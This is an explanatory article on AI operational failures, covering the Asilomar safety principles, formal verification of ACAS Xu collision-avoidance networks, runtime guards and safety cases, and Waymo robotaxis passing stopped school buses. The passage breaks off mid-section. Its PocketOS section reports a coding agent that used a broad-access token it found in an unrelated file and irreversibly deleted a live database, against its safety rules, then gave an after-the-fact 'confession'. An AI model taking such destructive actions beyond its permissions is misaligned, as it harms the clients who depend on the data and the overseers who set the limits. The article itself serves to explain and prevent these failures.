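# Operational failure of AI systems: safe operation, verification, and telling clients why a system failed

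## What safe operation, verification and an explained failure require

An operational failure of an AI system is harm or loss of service that arises while the system is in use. The fault may lie in the system, an update, its settings or the people who run it. Such failures are older than chatbots and have occurred in scoring programs, voice recognisers and driver assistance. They matter more now that companies connect AI systems to live data and let them act on it.

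PocketOS, a small American firm, makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent called Cursor deleted the firm's entire live database with a single call to Railway, the company that hosts it. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps. Cursor, made by Anysphere, was running Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. In Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the firm's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials, and that the deletion took nine seconds. By Saturday morning, according to Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, the rental companies had no booking records and customers were arriving to collect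 their cars.

People who rely on such a system can reasonably ask for three things. It should be safe and secure from first deployment through every update to withdrawal. Where possible, someone should verify this by proof, test or measurement against a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. If the system does harm, it should be possible to find the cause, and the clients who relied on the system should be told what it was.

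What each party owes the others depends on its role. Anthropic and Anysphere are providers because they develop and supply an AI system or model. PocketOS is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The rental companies are PocketOS's clients because they rely on its service under a contract. A traveller at the rental counter is an affected third party who has no contract with the providers or the deployer. One organisation can hold several roles at once. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of OpenAI, which both develops and deploys ChatGPT.

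### The Asilomar wording

The best-known wording of these requirements comes from the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, put the 23 principles together around a conference at Asilomar in California. Principle 6 (Safety) calls for AI systems to be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime, and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Principle 7 (Failure Transparency) reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why."

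The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the list of principles was drawn up. The organisers condensed existing reports into a draft, then revised it after surveying attendees before the meeting. At the conference, small groups discussed the wording and in several cases produced competing versions of a principle. In a final survey of all attendees, each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90%. That is broad agreement, but those surveyed were all guests of one institute, and the principles are not binding. The published list now has 5,720 signatures.

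Conn (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected researchers' reactions to principle 6. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, called it a "no brainer" on the face of it. However, its individual words raise problems.

John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE told Conn that the phrase about the operational lifetime mattered more than "safe and secure", which nobody would oppose. A car's design changes little after sale, so a crash test beforehand works fairly well. An AI system in service may get a new model, new instructions or new permissions next month, and a test from before the launch then no longer describes the system in use. Taken seriously, the phrase means testing again after every change.

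"Verifiably" is harder. Greene asked whether it means mathematical proof, which might be impossible, or only that someone has taken measures to make a good outcome likely, which may not be enough when there is a small risk of catastrophe. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, doubted that formal verification (proof, under stated assumptions, that a system meets given constraints) would scale to complex, learned behaviour. She added that people easily forget important constraints. That would be a problem even if proofs were easy to produce, because a proof covers only the constraints in the specification. Engineers have proved properties of some small neural networks, but for most AI systems in use, verification means tests and measurements. Havens was content with a checklist, because two parties who disagree about what "safe" means can still look at the same list and ask why items 11 to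 15 are missing.

The signatories did not settle who judges what is "applicable and feasible". On a natural reading, verification is applicable where someone can write a specification, and feasible where an affordable method exists. The provider, who also pays for the verification, will usually make both judgements. A client would do well to ask for the provider's reasons in writing.

The phrase "ascertain why" in the principle requires only that an explanation be possible. In practice, this means that a trace, the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions, has to exist before anything goes wrong. A failure also tends to have several causes. A contributing cause is a factor that helped to bring about the failure together with others, while a root cause is an underlying condition whose removal would have prevented it. One failure can have more than one root cause. The non-binding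 principles of Smart Dubai, the emirate's digital government office, echo Asilomar but assign responsibility to developers, who should build systems whose failures "can be traced and diagnosed". Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, found principle 7 and the neighbouring principle on judicial decisions helpful but "much too narrow". His concern was the public's understanding of advanced AI in general, whereas for operational failure the principle is too narrow in a different way.

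### Who has to hear about it

Neither principle identifies anyone who must be told why a system failed. A provider could find the cause, keep it secret and still comply fully with principle 7, so a duty to inform clients must come from another source.

The duty to explain a failure usually comes from a contract. It can require a supplier to report outages within a set time, keep logs and hand them over, but a small firm that buys a standard subscription mostly accepts the terms offered. A lawyer or financial adviser also owes the client care and candour whatever tools they use, and cannot pass that duty on to a software company, even though the company may hold all the facts. Regulation can require notice whether or not the parties agreed to it, as European Union law now does for some AI incidents. Affected third parties have no contract to rely on, so they depend on regulation and the courts.

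Discussions of transparency often treat finding a cause, publishing it and notifying the people affected as one job. Finding the cause requires an investigation, which can take months. The company usually publishes the cause in a post-mortem, a written account of what happened, why, and what will change. This teaches other engineers and also protects the company's reputation. A notice tells particular people how the failure affected their own data or service, and it has to go out before the investigation is finished. On that Saturday morning, a rental company needed to know which bookings were missing so that it could ring its customers, and an analysis of login credentials would not have helped. Even a frank and detailed post-mortem can leave a client with no idea whether the fault affected its own files.

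### Operational risk, and what AI adds to it

Banks used the term "operational risk" for this kind of problem long before anyone deployed a language model. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Definitions and application*, part of the international standards for bank capital, defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

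PocketOS fits nearly every part of the Basel definition. A login token had more power than its job needed, the founder did not know where his backups were, an agent deleted the wrong thing, and an outside host carried out the deletion at once. But the definition is meant for calculating how much capital a bank must hold, so it covers only the bank's own losses. A client's loss counts only when the bank has to pay for it. Clients are concerned first with their own losses, so the definition of operational failure given at the outset includes harm to anyone.

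AI changes how systems can fail. One reason is that AI systems learn behaviour and rules "not explicitly programmed", according to Smart Dubai's definition. In ordinary software an engineer can often find the faulty line, but a trained model's behaviour is spread across an enormous number of learned values. Output also varies between runs because language models commonly choose their words partly at random. An engineer who repeats the request that caused a failure may therefore get a harmless answer, and one passed test is weak evidence about the next run.

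Changes that the client did not make can also contribute to a failure. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that a developer lost his files after a safety mechanism at Anthropic automatically switched him to a different model. The outlet says the switch "may have contributed" to the loss. If it did, part of the cause was outside the developer's control, and he could not have tested for it in advance.

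A system is reliable if it consistently does what its makers intended, and safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. A car that won't start in the garage is unreliable but endangers nobody. Hoffmann uses the term "integration harm" for examples of the opposite, in which no malfunction is needed to explain the harm. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that matched shifts to predicted customer traffic, as intended, but left staff with short notice and wildly varying hours. Chicago police adopted ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number, and officers then took longer to reach emergency callers.

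Failure also differs from attack, in which somebody wants the harm and investigators can look for that person. "Secure" in principle 6 covers attacks, while the subject here is mostly failure. But a failure can resemble an attack. The agent at PocketOS used a valid token it had found in an unrelated file, as an intruder would have done.

### What fails at each stage

Hoffmann worked from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses. The database has since added the PocketOS deletion as its *Railway API* entry, number 1469. She found six mechanisms of harm. Three involve intent (misuse, attacks, and systems designed to harm). The others are AI failures (errors, malfunctions, declining performance, bias), failures of human oversight, and integration harm. In a random sample of 200 incidents, she linked 89 to AI failure, more than to any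 other mechanism. Because the database depends on journalism, that figure reflects what reporters notice and is not a failure rate.

She sorts her cases by mechanism. Most of them can also be placed along a system's operational life.

When a system is first deployed, the typical failure is an error that nobody caught in testing. Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set home care hours for people with disabilities, and many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and produced wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

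In daily use, the people who are supposed to supervise a system stop questioning it. The testing company ETS ran voice recognition on recordings of an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom to catch people who sat the test for others. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before a result was invalidated, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled visas and began deportations. Looking at the total instead of one recording at a time would have shown that something was badly wrong.

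The surroundings may later change while the system stays the same. During the coronavirus pandemic, search and recommendation algorithms built to promote popular and relevant items also promoted falsehoods about vaccines. Updates can also cause regressions, which are losses of quality or safety in something that worked before. Hoffmann notes that even fixing a known security weakness can create another one or make a model perform worse.

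Withdrawing a system from service gets the least attention. Typically, the service stops while others still depend on it, or the logs needed to explain an earlier harm are lost. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, mentions that McDonald's ended a trial of AI ordering "after thoughtful review". A restaurant can go back to taking orders by hand, but Crane's clients had fewer alternatives. Some had subscribed for five years and, as he put it, "literally cannot operate their businesses without us" (Raj, *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*).

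### Four questions for any incident

Incidents differ so much that they are hard to compare without fixed questions. Four are enough:

1. What did the provider or deployer promise?
2. What went wrong?
3. How did anyone find the cause?
4. Who heard what, and when?

At PocketOS, the promises did not cover every case. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor had its own. In ICAEW's account, the agent's reply quotes one rule as "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting storage at a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule as worded did not cover the deletion. This is the forgotten constraint that Dragan had in mind. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its web dashboard, but deletions made through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect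 at once.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side of the failure. The token gave access to the whole account, although Raj says PocketOS created it only to manage web domains. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make clear which kind to pick, and that the easiest route gave a token more access than the work required. A narrower token would have stopped the deletion and a delay would have made it reversible, so the token's broad access and the missing delay can each fairly be called a root cause. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. The post also advertises Railway's own agent tools, but it is credible on these points because they run against the company's interest.

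The parties established the cause from the actual command, which Railway could show, and from the agent's own account. When Crane asked the agent, it produced what he called a confession that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. The confession made the headlines, but it is much weaker evidence than the command. A language model asked why it did something writes a plausible answer after the event, and that answer may not match what caused the action. The two companies never fully agreed on who was to blame. Crane called Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's", while Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, spoke of a customer's rogue AI.

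Within about a day, Crane posted on X that the last three months of reservations were gone, because the newest backup he could find was three months old. He spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He could not have known that the data still existed, because Railway kept it in separate disaster backups that customers could not see. Ta Nea reports that Cooper restored everything from them within an hour on Sunday evening.

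## Proving properties of a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

The safety rules at PocketOS were written in English, and nobody could have proved beforehand that the agent would follow them. For some small neural networks, engineers have written the rules as inequalities and proved that the network's outputs always satisfy them. The best-known example is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that determines which way a drone should turn when another aircraft comes near.

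### From a lookup table to 45 networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. Engineers have been developing a newer one, ACAS X, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the original design as a lookup table of more than two gigabytes that pairs sensor measurements with advice. Because that is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, engineers trained neural networks to replace the table. An early prototype with 45 networks needed less than three megabytes.

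Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to the network: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which network to use. The previous advice has five possible values and the time has nine, so there are 45 networks.

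Each network has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (keep the present course), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The drone follows the advice with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also produces an output for every value in between, and simulations cannot show that all of those outputs are right.

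### A safety property as inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Their property 3 is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the drone. In the formal version, the situation is a set of bounds on the inputs:

- distance: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 feet
- angle to the intruder: −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees either side of straight ahead
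- relative heading: ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite
- speeds: v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960 feet per second

The score for "clear of conflict" is y₁, and the other four scores are y₂ to y₅. The property holds if, for every input within the bounds, at least one of y₂ to y₅ is smaller than y₁.

A verifier, the program that checks the property, searches for five input values within the bounds that violate it, meaning that y₁ ≤ y₂, y₁ ≤ y₃, y₁ ≤ y₄ and y₁ ≤ y₅ all hold. If it finds such values, an engineer can feed this counterexample to the network to reproduce the fault. If it shows that none exist, the property is true of all the infinitely many inputs within the bounds.

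### How a verifier decides

Each hidden neuron adds up its inputs, multiplied by learned weights, and adds a constant. It then applies an activation function, in these networks the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A neuron passes a positive sum through unchanged (it is active) and turns a negative sum into zero (it is inactive). This change at zero makes the problem hard, because without it the whole network would be one linear formula, and the standard simplex method for linear inequalities could settle the question quickly.

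Two neurons are enough to see why. Take an input x between −1 and 1, and let

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b.

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that takes the least computation is to propagate intervals through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the property because 2 is more than 1.5. The bound is loose because it includes the case where a and b are both 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

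The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds. If the property were instead that y never exceeds 0.8, the case x ≥ 0 would produce a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

Each neuron that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of possible cases, so n such neurons can give 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

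Practical verifiers work because they can avoid most of the cases. If x in the example only ranged from 0.2 to 1, the intervals alone would show that the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so no split would be needed. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, also puts off splitting for as long as it can. They demonstrate it on this pair of neurons by asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and repairs whatever is wrong. It raises y to 0.5, then a to 0.5 so that the sum is right, then the value going into the first neuron, then x. The value going into the second neuron becomes −0.5, its output stays at zero, and all the values are now consistent. Reluplex has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting.

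On the real networks, Reluplex split a neuron only after five repairs to it. After it had split about 10% of the neurons, the tightened bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

### From days to two minutes

The results for the ten properties, with total computing time, were as follows.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Holds on 41, unfinished on 4 | 110 |
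| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Fails on 35, holds on 1 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone follows: advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 |
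| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Fails | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, on another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 |

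A failed proof can reveal a mistake in the network or in the specification, and the two failures here were one of each. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. The researchers had already seen signs of the discrepancy in simulations and planned to remove it by retraining. Few explanations of a failure are better than such an input, because anyone with the network can run it and see the same wrong answer. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the networks were fine. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, which the property did not allow for.

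Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, and developers now compare them at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in Lisbon in July. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives sizes and times for 25 sets of problems. The ACAS Xu set had 186 problems, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. Each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds, and three of the seven tools solved all of them, including those Reluplex had failed to solve. Reluplex had taken 50 hours on property 6 alone, although it ran on a different machine. MathWorks' commercial software now has a worked example of checking these properties,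 *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*.

The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 learned values each, are among the smaller ones in the competition. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 VGGNet16 problems, but these only involved checking whether slight changes to the pixels of a given picture could change the label. Size is not the only obstacle. The α,β-CROWN team had shrunk a set of vision transformers (the architecture that language models also use) to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 learned values, but the tool settled only 62.5% of the problems for these networks, at 100 seconds each.

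### What the proofs leave out

Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the possible inputs, if the full range of each input is taken from property 7. That fraction is a poor measure of importance, since a close head-on approach is the situation that matters most, but the property also applies very late in the approach. At the speeds it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the last 1,800 feet in under a second. A strong turn changes the drone's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. If the two are at the same height, correct advice comes too late to help. The property is a good check that the network has learned something sensible, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other.

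Each proof concerns a single decision. In a real encounter the drone turns, the positions change, and the previous advice determines which network gives the next. A series of individually reasonable decisions can still lead to a collision, for example if the advice switches between left and right. To address this, Katz and colleagues proposed combining their method with earlier work on regions from which the lookup table's advice cannot lead to a collision, to show that following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart.

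Closed-loop verification addresses that problem. The verifier begins with a set of possible positions and speeds, computes every piece of advice the network could give for them, and uses the equations of motion to find everywhere the aircraft could be a moment later. It repeats this for the length of the encounter and checks that no reachable position is a collision. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for verifying networks that control moving systems, as a complement to VNN-COMP, which checks networks alone. Closed-loop verification is difficult because each step has to overestimate the reachable positions slightly to be safe, and the overestimates add up. The result also depends on what the engineers assume about the intruder, whose pilot may do something unexpected.

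Rounding is a more technical gap. The mathematics of Reluplex assumes exact arithmetic, but that is too slow on a large network, so the program uses floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the equations if it passed one millionth. They say this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct verdict. Eight years later, the organisers of VNN-COMP found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, the number of wrong or unsupported verdicts on the main problems rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, which came second, and from 2 to 20 for CORA, which came fourth, but stayed at zero for the winner.

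Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. SoundnessBench, a set of problems in the 2025 round, consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so no correct tool can prove any of them. But the results list 12 as verified by NeuralSAT and 18 by CORA. The set came from the team behind α,β-CROWN, the tool that found all 50 counterexamples. A client who is offered a "formally verified" network therefore has good reason to ask which tool produced the proof and whether a second one agrees. The organisers want tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check.

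All of these proofs also take the network's inputs as given. If a sensor reports an intruder at 2,500 feet when it is at 1,700, property 3 does not apply, and the network may advise "clear of conflict" without violating it. To account for small errors, verifiers can prove that the advice stays the same for every input within a distance δ of a given one. Katz and colleagues tried this at five arbitrary points. At one of them, a shift of up to 0.025 could not change the advice, but a shift of up to 0.05 could. They were able to prove this robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks.

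Robustness does not help when a perception system is consistently wrong about what is there. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recall the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown, and never worked out where she was heading. Because of these errors, a proof that the car always brakes for pedestrians in its path would not have protected her.

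### Putting a guard around the network

Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and Rushby, of the research institute SRI, come from aircraft and nuclear plant engineering. In those fields, they say, engineers must understand a critical component almost completely, including how it works, what could go wrong and why it won't. They consider this infeasible for most machine learning, so they prefer what they call the dependability perspective, in which engineers trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler ones. The ACAS Xu proofs belong to the "trustworthiness" perspective, in which engineers try to establish confidence in the learned component itself.

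The simpler component is a runtime guard, which checks the system's actions while it runs and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Their example is an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary. Neither uses machine learning, so engineers can verify both by established methods. An industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses this design. A guard could also enforce property 3 in flight, because a few comparisons are enough to detect when an intruder is within the bounds and the network advises "clear of conflict". The guard would still need a rule for choosing which turn to advise instead.

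Longer testing alone is not a practical way to show that the network is safe enough, as Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation shows. Commercial aircraft must keep catastrophic failures to about one in 10⁹ flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about even. Testing alone would therefore have to last around 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years, and would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem when they use statistics from miles driven to show that fatal crashes are very rare.

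Conventional software avoids this problem because engineers have evidence besides testing. If design and analysis have already made them 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, then n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more. Testing for 10,000 hours can then support the first 100,000 hours in service, and experience in service supports the years after that. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this reasoning may not apply to systems with learned components, because engineers lack the prior confidence. A proof of ten properties provides some of that confidence, but nobody has shown how much.

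Their argument has weaknesses, several of which they raise. A guard needs information about its surroundings. Checking position is easy, but a guard that stops a car hitting pedestrians has to recognise them, and for that it needs machine learning of its own. Simple guards such as automatic emergency braking avoid this, but they intervene late and abruptly and produce some false alarms. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Adding a second, independently developed AI system gives limited extra protection, because the same unusual situations tend to cause errors in both. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but there is no practical way to show that they are.

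The ACAS Xu networks also cast some doubt on the premise. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the networks' advice without understanding how the 13,000 values in a network produce it. So understanding the internals may not be necessary for small networks with a clear specification. The premise holds up better for hazards that nobody has listed, since a proof doesn't cover those and a well-designed guard may still catch some of them. A drone would be better protected with both a proof and a guard than with only one.

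Bloomfield and Rushby also said in 2024 that robustness guarantees had not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector. The 2025 competition included a simplified detector, with a much smaller network than the original and images of 52 by 52 pixels. This narrows the gap, but verification is still far from handling images from a real car's camera.

### What aviation authorities would need

Proofs about networks cover only part of what an aviation authority has to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the Overarching Properties, proposed as a basis for certifying civil aircraft in the United States. Of the three properties, intent requires the specification to be right and complete, correctness requires the implementation to meet it, and innocuity requires that anything in the implementation beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm. A verifier helps with correctness, but Property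 2 was a problem of intent. Innocuity is hard to establish for any trained network, because nobody can tell which learned values serve a given requirement and which are surplus.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a technical report on formal methods for machine learning with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in April 2023. The report is a sign of interest, but does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to prove anything. Collins has also given VNN-COMP three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The properties to be checked include monotonicity, which roughly means that the estimate must move in a consistent direction as the measurements change. Six of the seven tools settled all 62 problems, so for networks of this size, deciding which properties are enough is now a bigger obstacle to certification than the mathematics.

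### Why a language model has no such specification

The ACAS Xu properties can be written as inequalities because every input is a physical quantity with a unit and there are only five outputs. "Directly ahead", for example, becomes a range of angles. A language model's input and output can be any text, and no set of inequalities defines "a question about medication" or "harmful advice". The same request has countless wordings, and whether an answer is harmful may depend on who is asking. Without a formal definition of these terms, even a verifier that could handle billions of learned values would have no property to check.

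A problem set called safeNLP in the 2025 competition comes closest. Its designers take a sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, and make variants with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases. A language model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then draw the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the variants, and the verifier must prove that a small classifier puts every point in the box into the same category. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems with a limit of 20 seconds each, finding that the property held in 433 and failed in 647.

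Those are real proofs, but they cover only a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, not the model that turns sentences into numbers. The box also contains points that match no sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger language systems, which would make them a kind of runtime guard.

Without a proof, a provider or deployer has to rely on tests, guards and a safety case (a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Tests are necessary but prove less than people tend to think. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, an agent that has completed 10,000 tasks without a disaster has only about an even chance of completing another 10,000 without one, assuming the model and the kind of work stay the same.

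Guards work well where the agent's text turns into an action. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a good example, because it is ordinary code and works regardless of the agent's reasoning. Guards work much less well on the text itself. Judging whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous requires interpreting it, so the guard is usually another language model, prone to similar mistakes.

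In a safety case, a main claim rests on smaller claims, and each of these rests on evidence. For an agent like the one at PocketOS, the main claim could be that no single deletion by the agent can permanently destroy the clients' bookings. It might rest on these:

- The agent's credentials do not allow it to delete storage. Evidence: someone tried with those credentials, and the host refused.
- Any deletion can be undone for 48 hours. Evidence: a trial deletion and recovery through every interface.
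- A recent backup exists where the agent cannot reach it. Evidence: a dated test in which staff restored it.

None of this requires predicting what the language model will do, so the evidence still holds if the model changes, though not if the credentials or host change. In April 2026 the first two claims were false, and Crane could not have supported the third. Spending an afternoon writing the safety case would probably have exposed all of this. But the case would not have covered an agent that quietly changes the dates of bookings, because its main claim is only about deletion. Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to attack a safety case because its author is badly placed to notice a missing hazard.

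They also say that logging may be a critical function, although it prevents no accidents. Their example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose failures were very difficult to demonstrate conclusively. An investigator can repeat an ACAS Xu decision with the network and its five input numbers. A language model may give a different answer even when it receives the full text of the same request again, so the safety case needs a further claim that the trace of the agent's actions is complete and that the agent cannot delete it.

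## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

The rule for a stopped school bus is clear, whereas nobody can precisely specify what makes an answer harmful. Drivers in all 50 American states must stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged sign on the driver's side) extended, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo changed the software in November and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. A year later the federal regulator opened an investigation into whether the change had worked.

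Waymo is both provider and deployer, since it writes the driving software, owns the cars and runs the taxi service. Its passengers are its clients, and the children getting on and off the buses are affected third parties. Waymo promises everyone that its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, which may well be true despite the failures described here.

### The August release

A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States must describe the defect on a standard form to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Waymo gave its account of the cause in one of these forms, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

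Waymo's software has a feature that moves the car out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, when a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove it out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

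The feature was older than the release, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the new predictions. The regression therefore came from two parts of the software combined, so an engineer who reviewed only the new part could easily have missed it. Waymo does not explain why its tests before the release failed to catch it.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm retracted. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street next to a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and along the other side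 past the stop arm. Neither document makes clear whether these were the same event.

NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local station, WXIA-TV, had broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. When the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, its form listed one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

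In October, Waymo's engineers found out why their cars were passing stopped buses more often. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

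### What the school districts counted

Atlanta's public schools reported six cases since May 2025, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). This suggests that the first case was in May. If so, an August release cannot have caused that case.

When the Austin school district wrote to Waymo on 20 November, it had documented 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* gives these hours, which total more than eight a day and include both rush hours. Waymo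 had evidently told the district about its software updates by then, because the district called them "clearly not working as intended" in the letter, as quoted by Government Technology.

A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused to suspend service during those hours. He said the company had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete.

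Waymo's recall report attributes only 12 citations to the August defect, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. At least seven of Austin's first 19 cases are therefore missing from that count. Some of these may not have led to a citation. Others may have had a different cause, in which case a fix for the August defect would not have prevented them.

### A recall with no owners to notify

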